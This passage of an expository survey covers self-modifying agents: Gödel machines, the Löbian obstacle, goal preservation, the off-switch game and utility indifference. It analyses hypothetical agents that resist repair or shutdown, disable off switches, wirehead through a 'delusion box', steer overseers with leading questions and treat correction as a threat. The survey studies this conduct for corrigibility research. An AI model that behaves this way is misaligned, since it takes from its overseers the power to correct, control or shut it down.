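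### Ways round the obstacle within logic

In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein avoids the falsehoods by having each system prove only that the next one is consistent, not that everything the next one proves is true.

If an agent knows that its successor's proof system is consistent, it can trust proofs that some checkable event never happens, but not proofs that one eventually will. Suppose the successor proves "the robot never breaks a parcel", and a computer can calculate whether the robot breaks one on any given day. If the robot were going to break one on day 12, the successor's system could prove this too, by calculating what happens up to day 12, and would then contradict itself. So if the system is consistent, the robot never breaks a parcel. The same argument does not work for "the robot will press the button on some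 day", because no calculation up to a particular day can show that this is false.

Fallenstein and Soares extend this to utilities by giving later rewards less weight. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If switching is worth 0.6 in total and carrying on is worth 0.7, five steps are enough to show that carrying on is better. The weights after step five add up to about 0.03, so the program that switched can end with at most 0.63, while the other already has at least 0.67. A finite calculation would therefore disprove "switching is at least as good" if it were false, and an agent using Fallenstein's sequence can justify any number of rewrites. The drawback is that the utility function has to give later steps less weight, which some designers may not want.

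Parametric polymorphism, another of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's solutions, lets every generation use the same axiom system. The system contains a symbol, κ, for an unspecified whole number. In one version, if κ is greater than 0 and the system proves a statement about κ, the agent may conclude that the statement holds for κ − 1.

Suppose the goal is to break no parcels during the next κ days. The robot can check that today is safe. Its successor will act tomorrow only if it has proved that no parcels will break during the following κ days, and from this the robot may conclude that none will break for κ − 1 days. Adding today gives the κ days the robot had to prove safe. The successor can use the same argument, so it does not weaken from one successor to the next. The agent still presses the button at once, because κ might be 0, and then it cannot rely on tomorrow. For the same reason, it cannot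 use this argument to leave a one-off job to a successor, even when the successor is much better placed to do it.

The mathematician Nik Weaver, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then only has to decide whether to accept particular conclusions, which is easier than deciding whether to give another agent general permission to act. Weaver says that for a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. This would limit a Gödel machine's freedom to rewrite itself, but its designers would always know which part makes the final decision.

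### Trust without proof

Other researchers have tried to require reasonable confidence instead of proof. Ordinary probability theory is not enough, because it gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, including truths nobody has worked out yet. Whether a set of axioms is consistent is a mathematical question, so an agent unsure of the answer needs a theory of uncertainty about mathematics.

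In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements much as a market sets prices. Simple programs bet on the statements, and the inductor keeps adjusting its prices so that no program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the inductor now gives a 10% chance that a certain distant digit of π is 7. For the cases in which its estimate next year will be above 80%, its present estimate is also about 80% or more. It has come to trust its future judgement without proving that judgement correct, so Löb's theorem does not prevent this kind of trust.

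This self-trust holds only in the long run, and the theory gives no bound on how long that is. A logical inductor's early estimates can be almost anything. The result also covers only beliefs, so an agent that trusts its successor's beliefs may still have reason to doubt how the successor will act on them.

In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport prove tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. They credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In their terms, an agent trusts its future self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the opportunity. Their agents use updateless decision theory, so they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before knowing what situation they would face.

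The main theorem gives conditions under which such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Suppose the delivery robot could commit tonight to taking the road if it rains tomorrow. If it waits, it will choose tomorrow by the same standard it would use tonight, so it expects tomorrow's choice to be at least as good and gains nothing by committing now. The robot doesn't need to know which route it will choose, so the result is consistent with Yudkowsky's point about Deep Blue.

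However, the theorem depends on strong assumptions, one of which rules out failures of coordination between an agent's choices. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, it expects $4 from red and $2 from green, so it may press red twice, and an agent like this would gain by rewriting itself.

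Another assumption is that the agent does not underestimate how good its future choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. If the best route tomorrow will be worth 8 units but the robot expects its choice to be worth only 6, it may prefer to commit tonight to a route worth 7.

The theorem also requires each modification to change only one future response and to trigger no other modification. A new proof searcher would affect almost everything a Gödel machine did afterwards, so the theorem does not cover the rewrites that cause the most trouble. Demski and colleagues expect that they can relax this condition but not remove it. They point out that an agent cannot learn whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

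Demski (2026), in *understanding trust project update*, describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The 2025 theorems assume that self-modifications are a separate class of actions and always work as intended. In the second paper, any action might disrupt the agent's computation, which is closer to the situation of a robot whose processor could get wet in a puddle.

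*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, published on a personal website, claims to go further by letting the agent underestimate its future choices, as long as the average shortfall shrinks to zero as the agent learns. But a serious mistake may barely change the average. One rewrite that loses 1,000 units adds only 0.001 to the average over a million decisions, and if the rewrite destroys the part that learns, the agent may never make that many. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says on its page *Abram Demski* that Demski's current project is about when one logical inductor should trust another. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents AI progress.

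Some of those involved have given up on the older approach, Löbian tiling. In an online discussion, *seeking collaborators*, one participant reports losing interest in it because the probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. The probabilistic results avoid the obstacle, but so far they give an agent much less than a Gödel machine would need. They show that an agent need not want to change itself, whereas Schmidhuber wanted a machine that could tell which changes were improvements.

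### How far the obstacle binds a Gödel machine

The target theorem is about one particular switch, so a Gödel machine does not have to prove that all its successor's theorems will be true, as long as it can show in some other way that this switch is worthwhile.

Suppose a robot can never earn more than 1 unit an hour and has 100 hours left. It now earns 0.2 units an hour, and it has found a simple program without a proof searcher that earns 0.95 units an hour, or 95 in total. It can work out exactly what this program will do, so it does not need to trust it. The value of carrying on with its current program is harder to work out. If the robot's axioms were inconsistent, its searcher might immediately approve a perfect program worth 100 units, and the robot cannot rule this out. But suppose it can prove from the searcher's code that no other rewrite could begin for ten hours. Carrying on is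 then worth at most 10 × 0.2 + 90 × 1 = 92 units, whatever the searcher approves afterwards. The robot can prove that 95 is more than 92, so it switches. Fallenstein and Soares have identified a real difficulty, but a machine can sometimes overcome it by proving a simple upper limit on what it could earn by waiting.

A machine can also improve its problem solver while leaving its searcher alone. Suppose a faster route planner would earn the robot 0.3 units an hour instead of 0.2, and the robot can prove that its searcher will approve the same later rewrites at the same times with either planner. Any bad rewrite would then do the same harm with either planner, so the robot gains 0.1 units an hour until the next rewrite and loses nothing afterward. The robot can prove this without assuming that its searcher approves only good rewrites.

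Now suppose the change doubles the speed of the searcher. The next rewrite will come after 20 hours instead of 40, which helps only if the rewrite is good. It will be good if the machine's axioms are sound, but the machine cannot prove in general that they are. Schmidhuber expected that a machine might easily prove the value of speeding up one of its searcher's subroutines. This is plausible if the saved time goes to the problem solver, but if it goes to finding more rewrites, the machine has to rely on proofs it has not found yet.

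A machine with a limited lifetime could in principle avoid this problem by checking every proof that its successor would have time to write. But it would be doing the successor's work in advance, which would take far more computation than a faster searcher could save.

A Gödel machine can therefore still rewrite itself, but the obstacle makes some rewrites much harder to justify than others. The easy ones include rewrites that leave the successor unable to rewrite itself by proof. The hard ones are improvements to the searcher, which Schmidhuber was counting on to speed up the search. Without a working Gödel machine, it is hard to say how many useful rewrites the obstacle would block in practice.

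### Improving the standard of proof from inside

Suppose the designers offer the new axiom "T₀ is consistent" to the third-generation robot, which uses T₀. They believe the axiom, and with it the robot could accept the 10 units it turned down before. But the robot has to prove from its present axioms that adding the new one would raise its utility. It would gain 10 units if T₀ is consistent and lose 990 if the computer ever found a contradiction. Because it cannot prove that the computer will never find one, it leaves its axioms as they are.

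The dust robot refused its repair because it could prove that the repair would bring in less dust. The robot with T₀ cannot prove that the new axiom would help, but it has no proof of harm either, so it has less reason to stop its designers from adding the axiom themselves. A refund like the one for the coin machine could cover a loss on this contract, but insuring the robot against every decision in which it might use the axiom would be much harder.

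The designers cannot prove the new axiom from T₀ either. Their confidence comes from stronger assumptions, or from decades in which mathematicians have used such systems without finding a contradiction. People accept a better standard of proof on evidence that does not count under the old one, but a Gödel machine can do this only if its current axioms already imply that it should.

Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues more generally, in algebraic terms, that modification always depends on something outside the operation, and that the usual structure of self-reference collapses when a system modifies that too. A Gödel machine avoids the collapse by changing one thing at a time. It can replace its axioms, but the old ones must stay in place to supply the proof while it decides whether to do so.

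### Stable goals and correct goals

Most of this research aimed to make an agent's goals last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted those goals to carry over to the agent's successors, and the 2015 report by Fallenstein and Soares presents reliable reasoning about successors as one part of keeping advanced AI aligned with human interests. Preserving goals is sensible if the first agent has the right goal.

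But none of these methods checks whether the goal is right. A dust robot that used parametric polymorphism could start a line of successors that all counted dust, with every generation able to prove that the next would keep collecting. A complete solution to the Löbian obstacle could even make the original mistake harder to correct, because a dust robot that cannot justify a better proof searcher is likely to improve more slowly, giving its designers longer to notice what it is doing.

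Demski and colleagues extend trust to include people. An AI that trusts people would not want to interfere when they modify it. They also consider whether people can trust the AI, which they think may be more important than whether the AI trusts its successors. To judge this, they ask whether people would have reason to wish the AI had been built differently. The dust robot's owners would have reason to wish this, even if many generations of robots had approved of one another.

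## Everitt and colleagues: which agents keep their goals?

An agent can keep its goals without proving anything. Everitt and colleagues study agents that can change any part of themselves at any moment, with no proof requirement and no limit on how well they reason. Some of these agents would give up their utility function at the first opportunity and others would keep it indefinitely, depending on how they value the future.

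### Actions that change the agent

In the model, an agent performs one action per step and then receives a percept, the input from its sensors. Its policy gives the next action for every possible history of actions and percepts. Its belief gives the probability of each percept after each action. The utility function gives every step a score between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ reduces the value of later scores. With γ = 0.9, a score of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

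Everitt and colleagues give each action two parts. The agent chooses something to do in the world, such as a chess move, and the policy that will pick its next action. In another version, the second part is the utility function that the agent will maximize from the next step on. The agent can stay unchanged by choosing its current policy or utility function again. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification, because a single policy can prescribe different actions after different experiences. But an accident can count if it changes the agent's future policy, as when a Mars rover hits a rock and damages its computer.

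The main results assume "modification-independence", which means that neither the utility function nor the belief depends on the agent's changes to itself. The agent gets no reward or penalty for a change itself, and a change affects the world only through what the agent then does. The dust robot's designers broke this condition when they offered it dust for installing a new function, so the results do not cover such offers.

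### Three ways of valuing the future

Let u₁ be the agent's present utility function, u₂ the function it will have at the next step, and so on. Let h₁ be the history up to the end of the present step, h₂ the history one step later, and so on. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of valuing an action:

- Hedonistic: E[ u₂(h₁) + γ u₃(h₂) + γ² u₄(h₃) + … ], if the present policy chooses all later actions
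- Ignorant: E[ u₁(h₁) + γ u₁(h₂) + γ² u₁(h₃) + … ], if the present policy chooses all later actions
- Realistic: E[ u₁(h₁) + γ u₁(h₂) + γ² u₁(h₃) + … ], if each later action comes from the policy in force at the time

The hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it will have afterwards. The ignorant agent uses its current utility function but overlooks how a change would affect its own later behaviour. The realistic agent also uses its current function, but accounts for that effect.

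In their chess example, the agent enters its moves through a text interface, and a bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose each step is one game, a win scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The agent wins 60% of its games, which is the best it can do, and γ is 0.9. If it installs the new function, it will play the current game as usual, then move at random and lose every later game. It could instead keep its utility function and install a program that resigns every game after the current one.

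| Change | Hedonistic value | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Install the function that always returns 1 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Install the program that resigns | 6 | 6 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent installs the new function, because a score of 1 for every game is worth 10 whether it wins or loses. The ignorant agent assumes that it will go on playing as it does now, so it sees no difference between the three options and might ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent makes neither change, because it foresees that after either one it would get only the 0.6 it expects from the present game.

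### The three theorems

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. For the hedonistic agent, no policy is better than one that always installs the function returning 1. After that, the agent has no reason to do its original job. In the worst case, it aims only to survive so that it can keep receiving its scores, and it tries to stop anyone from restoring the old function. It might instead be indifferent to being switched off. Their paper does not determine which would happen.

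The theorem about ignorant agents concerns policies that do not react to past modifications. Replacing one planned self-modification with another does not change the ignorant value of such a policy, so an optimal ignorant agent may or may not modify itself. Designers can easily build an agent like this if they think of it as standing outside the world it acts on. An agent can know that it can change itself and still be ignorant in this sense, because its way of valuing actions leaves that knowledge out.

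The theorem about realistic agents applies when the initial policy is optimal by the realistic value. However the agent later changes itself, its policy at each step does as well by the original utility function u₁ as the initial policy would have. The proof proceeds step by step. If a new policy would choose a worse action after some possible percept, installing it would have a lower expected value than keeping the initial policy, so an optimal agent would not install it.

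The agent can still change itself in ways that don't affect its expected utility. It may install a policy that plays a different but equally good opening, or one that plays badly in positions it will never reach. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had shown earlier that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is safe by the standard of u₁, which is more useful to a designer who cannot choose which optimal policy the agent will follow.

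This model does not require proofs. An agent will keep its goals if it foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present utility function, even if that function does not penalize self-modification. This helps designers, who might find it hard to write a penalty that blocks harmful changes but allows a faster program. Everitt and colleagues also measure performance by u₁, so they call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well. They assume that u₁ is what the designers want.

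A realistic agent also protects u₁ against some changes that its designers planned. If they intend the utility function to change as the agent learns about people's values, the agent will have an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. An agent can also remove its own exploration. For example, a delivery robot might be designed to take a random route one day in 20 in case its map is wrong. If its current belief implies that these trips waste time, it may remove the routine and never discover a mistake in the map.

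### The Gödel machine as a realistic agent

Everitt and colleagues use the Gödel machine to illustrate policy modification. The machine's target theorem uses what they call the realistic way of valuing the future, which applies the present utility function and takes all later rewrites into account. A hedonistic agent would have an incentive to adopt the bogus utility function that people asked Schmidhuber about, but a Gödel machine with sound axioms would not.

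The theorem about realistic agents does not apply directly to Gödel machines, because it assumes that the agent already acts optimally at the start. Such an agent has nothing to gain from changing itself, so a Gödel machine in its position would never find a strict improvement. A real Gödel machine may start with a poor problem solver. Thinking also takes no time in the model, but saving time is one of the main reasons a Gödel machine would rewrite itself.

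The initial problem solver does not have to value the future realistically either. It could be a learning program that ignores how its actions affect its own hardware. Ordinary actions need no proof, so such a program could drive a Mars rover into a rock. The machine is certain to apply the realistic standard only when it uses the proof searcher to change itself.

### Maximal reward for becoming a trivial program

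In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the environment does not respond to the agent's code. Orseau and Ring (2011) drop that restriction in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*. Their agents resemble Hutter's AIXI, except that they can modify their own code and the environment can read it. The environment can therefore reward an agent for being a particular program.

Orseau and Ring use this to construct the Simpleton Gambit, which tests whether an agent would modify itself to its own detriment. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it, the agent can get a higher reward than any other choice would bring, but only by making itself unable to do anything except a default action. An agent that maximizes utility accepts this trade.

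Suppose a Gödel machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.6 units a step, or 600 in total. The environment offers 1 unit a step if the machine replaces itself with a program that does nothing. If the machine can prove that the offer is genuine, it can prove that accepting would earn 1,000 units. If the offer might be false, and the machine would earn nothing after accepting a false offer, then accepting is worthwhile only if the chance that the offer is genuine is above 60%. If the machine misjudges that chance and accepts, it cannot undo the replacement.

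The machine judges the offer by its present utility function and foresees every consequence, yet it ends up with no utility function. So "keeping its goals" is a slightly misleading description of what a realistic agent does. The agent does whatever best serves its present goals, which usually means keeping them, because a later version with the same goals will work towards them.

A companion paper, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considers agents that can tamper with their own percepts. They do this with a "delusion box", which sits between the world and the agent's sensors and runs whatever program the agent gives it. Of the four agents the paper compares, the one that maximizes reward uses the box to set its reward to 1 at every step. It doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that it has a working box, and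 that if it has one but doesn't use it, its reward will average 0.5 per step. Using the box then gives an expected reward of at least 0.7 per step, while not using it gives at most 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65, even if the agent would get the maximum reward in a world without a box.

An agent that seeks a particular goal uses the box to show itself observations that satisfy the goal, and an agent that wants to predict its percepts uses the box to make them predictable. Only the agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it can learn more from the world outside. Ring and Orseau add in a footnote that a Gödel machine would not prevent an agent from using the box. Schmidhuber's rule against overwriting input memory doesn't help, since the box alters the signal before it reaches that memory.

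An agent whose box always delivers full reward has little left to gain, but it can still lose its code. Ring and Orseau examine a simple case in which the environment might replace the agent with a trivial program whose box always delivers 0. The best reward-maximizing agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its own code. The reward maximizer would treat an attempt to correct its program as a threat, even though nobody gave it survival as a goal.

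In *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) go further and let the environment carry out all the agent's computations. This makes it hard to say which actions count as self-modification, because any change to the world might also change the agent.

### Small errors that grow

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always picks the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the rest of the model but assume only that, whatever has happened so far, the value of the agent's chosen action is at most a small amount, ε, below the best available. They find that such an agent can make changes to itself that eventually ruin it.

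Suppose an agent scores 1 at each step when it does its job and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, doing the job forever is worth 10. Let ε be 0.1. At step 1, the agent considers a sequence of programs, each of which installs the next. The first 44 do the job, and all later ones do nothing. Seen from step 1, the lost scores are worth only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, which is less than ε, so the agent may accept the sequence. At step 45, the agent stops working for good, and the loss measured from that step is the full 10.

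The agent could not do this if it were unable to modify itself. At step 45, it would still choose actions within 0.1 of the best, which rules out doing nothing forever because that falls short by 10. The self-modifying agent has replaced the program that kept to this limit with one that only had to meet it when judged from step 1.

Tětek and colleagues show that the expected loss at step t, compared with what the initial policy would achieve from there, can be as large as

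min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ) )

A loss at step t is multiplied by γᵗ⁻¹ when the agent evaluates it from step 1, so a loss that appears as ε at the start can be ε / γᵗ⁻¹ when it arrives. The second term is the most that any agent can lose. In the example, the limit is about 1 by step 23 and reaches the maximum of 10 by step 45. The possible decline is slower when the agent discounts less heavily. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the maximum is 100, and the limit does not reach it until about step 690.

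The result describes the worst case, so a typical agent might do much better. It also matters only to people who care more about the distant future than the agent's discounting implies, because the agent never loses more than 0.1 by its own measure at step 1. But designers often use discounting because it makes calculations easier, and may still want the agent to work properly at step 45.

Setting ε to 0 gives a shorter proof of the theorem about realistic agents. Tětek and colleagues add that the equality holds with probability 1, not in every case. The two versions differ only for percepts to which the agent assigns zero probability, and the definitions in both papers exclude these. But a Gödel machine's axioms might rule out a percept that does occur, and the machine would have had no reason to choose a successor that can cope with it.

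Other kinds of error do not grow in this way. Suppose the agent always picks the best action by its own utility function, but that function differs from the intended one by up to 0.01 at every step. With γ = 0.9, its choices can fall short of the best by up to 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2 out of 10, and this limit is the same at every step, with or without self-modification. The losses from small errors in the agent's beliefs, or in how much it discounts the future, also have constant limits.

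These errors do not compound, because the agent never makes a change that looks harmful by its own utility function. But the limit does not help much when the original error is large. An error of 0.5 allows a loss of 10, the largest loss possible, and the dust robot's function may well be that far off.

### Whether proofs would stop the decline

A Gödel machine with sound axioms would reject the sequence that stops working at step 45. Doing the job forever is worth 10 and the sequence is worth about 9.9, so neither the strict nor the relaxed target theorem is true.

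But a machine can prove that a rewrite is an improvement and still perform worse later, if its utility function discounts heavily. Suppose the chess program that wins 60% of its games runs inside a Gödel machine. Its searcher has found a program that wins 70% of the next 44 games, then loses every game after that and cannot rewrite itself. With γ = 0.9, the new program is worth about 6.93. If the searcher would find nothing better, carrying on is worth only 6, so the target theorem is true.

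Schmidhuber's typical utility function avoids this problem because it adds up rewards over the machine's life without discounting them. If the machine has 1,000 games left, carrying on is worth 600 wins and the new program is worth about 31. The formula of Tětek and colleagues also suggests this, since γ is 1 without discounting and the first term stays at ε. They leave the full analysis of an undiscounted, finite lifetime to future work.

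A machine that requires proof must forgo improvements it cannot prove. *The Self-Improvement Problem* gives a simple argument that every automatic gate either misses some improvements in this way or lets bad changes through. Suppose a gate always reaches a decision, and someone submits a program that first runs the gate on a copy of itself. The program then does badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is a mistake.

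The paper extends the argument to gates that use random numbers and are wrong at most a third of the time. A Gödel machine with sound axioms and a time limit on its proofs would reject the contrary program and miss an improvement. Few designers would mind losing that program, but the Löbian obstacle can also keep the machine from adopting more useful ones.

Designers could reduce this burden by testing each new program for a limited time instead of requiring a proof about its whole future, but they could then guarantee only that the test score improves. *The Self-Improvement Problem* constructs a series of updates that each raise the test score and lower the true score.

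### Proofs of an immediate gain

Proofs can also fail to prevent decline if they cover only the immediate effect of a change. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study a learner that changes itself only after a formal proof that the change immediately raises its utility, given the evidence it already has. They show that such changes can make a learnable task unlearnable.

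In their example, the learner sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, such as 3x² − x + 2. The polynomial's degree is its highest power of x. A polynomial of degree 9 can sort any ten distinct points in any way. Suppose the learner's utility is its score on ten examples, two of which have the wrong label. Each increase in degree that fits one more label raises the score, which is trivial to prove. But a learner that fits the wrong labels may sort new points worse than before.

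Wang and colleagues prove that the learner is guaranteed to remain able to learn from any source of data only if there is a fixed limit on the complexity of all the rules its changes could lead it to use. They measure complexity by the largest number of points that a family of rules can classify in every possible way, which is 10 for polynomials of degree 9. If the degree can rise without limit, no amount of data guarantees good results on new points.

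The flaw lies in the utility function that Wang and colleagues give the learner. The Gödel machine's target theorem covers all future utility. If that utility comes from sorting new points correctly, a perfect score on old points proves nothing without an axiom connecting old points to new ones. If that axiom is false, the machine could prove that the same harmful changes are worth making. Wang and colleagues assume that every example comes independently from one unchanging source, which may not be true of a machine that affects its surroundings.

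They propose accepting a change only if it reduces errors on a separate set of examples by a chosen margin and keeps complexity below a limit that depends on the amount of data. This limit can also delay good changes. If the right rule needs a polynomial of degree 12 but the data support only degree 8, the learner has to wait for more examples.

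## Utility functions written to allow correction

The dust robot refuses the repair because its initial utility function counts only dust. Its designers could instead have written a function that gives a high score when the robot accepts correction. The rule that protected the dust function would then help them by protecting this one. They might make the robot uncertain about what it should value, so that it gains by learning from people, or they might write one function that covers both its ordinary work and what it should do when somebody presses a button.

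### Learning the utility function from people

Armstrong credits Daniel Dewey, among others, with the suggestion that agents learn their values during development. Dewey's "value learners", which he described in 2011, start with several candidate utility functions. They give each one a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that changes with the evidence. A value learner scores a possible history h by

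P(U₁ | h) × U₁(h) + P(U₂ | h) × U₂(h) + …

where P(U₁ | h) is its credence in function U₁ after that history. This whole formula is the agent's initial utility function. The designers still have to choose the candidates and decide what counts as evidence for each.

Suppose a robot has two candidate utility functions, and gives function 1 a credence of 0.6 and function 2 a credence of 0.4. Action a is worth 100 under function 1 and −100 under function 2, while action b is worth 20 under both. The robot can ask its owner which function is right, which reduces utility by 5 but gets a reliable answer. It will then choose a if she says function 1 and b if she says function 2.

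| Option | Credence in function 1 is 0.6 | Credence is 0.97 | Credence is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do a at once | 20 | 94 | 100 |
| Do b at once | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Ask first | 63 | 92.6 | 95 |

At a credence of 0.6, asking has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 − 5 = 63, and acting at once has an expected utility of 20. A proof gate would reject a rewrite that removed the question, because it would lower the robot's expected utility by 43. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove more generally that, under broad conditions, an agent that is unsure of its own values gains expected utility by pausing to refine them.

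The robot stops asking once its credence in function 1 passes about 0.96, because the answer is no longer worth 5 units. It may still keep the ability to ask, since later evidence could lower its credence, but no evidence can lower a credence of 1. Asking then only lowers expected utility by 5 units, so deleting the question passes a proof gate. If function 2 was right, the robot will keep choosing an action worth −100, with no way left to discover the mistake.

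A small mistake by the designers could cause this. Suppose they make it an axiom that the owner's answers are always correct. If she mishears the question, a single wrong answer raises the credence from 0.6 to 1. If they instead allow a 1% chance of a wrong answer, the credence rises to about 0.993, and one contrary answer brings it back to 0.6. A value learner can therefore correct a mistake that the dust robot could not, if the right function is among its candidates.

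An agent that consults people to learn from them has less reason to do so as it learns. Once it has learned everything it can from them, it has no further reason to defer to them, even if they still object to what it is doing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses this problem.

The designers can also be wrong about what the agent should learn. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that maximizes the internal satisfaction of all humans, built by programmers who expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. But it would resist if the programmers tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain only about how best to satisfy them, not about whether satisfaction is the right goal.

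An agent may also influence the answers it gets. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) considers agents that maximize their expected score by whichever reward function they end up learning. Such an agent can choose a course of action that is certain to be worse by every candidate function. Suppose a finished job scores 100 units by function 1 and 50 by function 2, and the agent gives the functions credences of 0.6 and 0.4. If it learns honestly, it expects 80 units. If it could give up 5 units to ask a leading question that always gets the answer "function 1", it would expect 95. It would therefore ask the question, losing 5 units by either function, to ensure that function 1 applies.

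A proof gate would approve the leading question. The fault is in the designers' rule for evidence, which treats an answer as informative even when the robot has determined it in advance. With a better rule, the robot's credences would stay at 0.6 and 0.4, and it would have no reason to ask the question.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied uncertainty about values to a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot wants to maximize a person's utility, but it does not know exactly what a planned action is worth to her. It can act immediately and bypass her, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or announce its plan and wait for her to allow it or press the switch. The robot's incentive to wait is

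Δ = E[ π(U) × U ] − max( E[U], 0 )

where U is the value of the action to her and π(U) is the probability that she allows it. If Δ is positive, waiting is better than both alternatives.

If the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20, acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. A person who always chooses correctly will stop the action if it is harmful, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, and Δ is 6. A Gödel machine with this utility function could not justify a rewrite that disabled the switch, because the rewrite would reduce its expected utility from 7 to 1.

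Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative when the person is rational. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The result depends on the robot learning something about U from her choice. If the robot believed her choice was unrelated to U, it would never do better by waiting.

A robot will defer to a person who makes mistakes only if it is uncertain about the action's value. If she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting in the example is still worth 5.7. But if the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, waiting is worth only 9, so it acts without waiting for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which models the person as communicating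 her preferences to the robot, also finds that a robot facing a person with limited rationality must be uncertain in order not to disable its off switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too uncertain about what a person wants will keep waiting for her and be too inefficient to be useful, so designers cannot simply make it as uncertain as possible. The robot in the game also has only one source of information about the person's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if it had another, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

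### When the learner contains a mistake

In the off-switch game, the robot obeys because a shutdown command is evidence about what the person wants. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this is desirable. Such a robot can sensibly ignore a toddler's command, but it can also ignore its designers' commands if a programming error makes it misread the evidence.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a small example. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the framework behind the off-switch game. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50.

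There is a 10% chance that a programmer made a sign error and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The risky action then appears to be worth 2 or 54, both above 1, so the robot never chooses the safe action, whatever it learns about θ. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the person's average payoff by 2.5 units. The other 95% of cases can contribute at most 1.45, so she loses at least 1.05 units on average, whatever she tells the robot.

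Adding a shutdown command does not help, because shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty robot believes that carrying on is worth at least 2 whatever θ is. The theorem about the off-switch game does not apply, because it assumes that the robot reasons correctly about the person's reward, whereas this robot is certain of its faulty formula even though it is uncertain about θ.

Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down on command. The person can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which yields an average of 0.9 units. But the faulty robot will avoid the place where the command works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes it obey, but the correctly programmed robot then also shuts down instead of working.

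Testing whether the robot understands people is not enough either. In another of Carey's examples, a robot first observes a person, and acts on its own judgement only if it predicted her choices accurately. She always chooses a good action over a bad one, but the robot's software represents both as the same action. The robot therefore predicts every choice correctly, passes the test and then always performs the bad action. If shutting down were the good action, the robot would ignore every command to do so.

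Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module that programmers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. A Gödel machine's designers could build the module into its hardware, which rewrites do not change. They would still have to make sure that the machine had no reason to damage or avoid the module.

### One function for work and for shutdown

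A utility function can directly specify what the agent should do when somebody presses the button, so the agent does not have to treat the button as evidence. Soares and colleagues combine U_N, a function for normal work that may contain mistakes, with U_S, a function that rewards a safe shutdown. The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does.

This makes the agent care which of the two will apply. If normal work is worth 100 and shutting down is worth 10, the agent will try to prevent anyone from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 200, it will try to get someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

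To remove both incentives, Soares and colleagues adapt a technique by Armstrong called utility indifference. They add a compensating term, f, to the shutdown function:

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁), if somebody presses it

f(a₁) = E[ U_N | not pressed; a₁ ] − E[ U_S | pressed; a₁ ]

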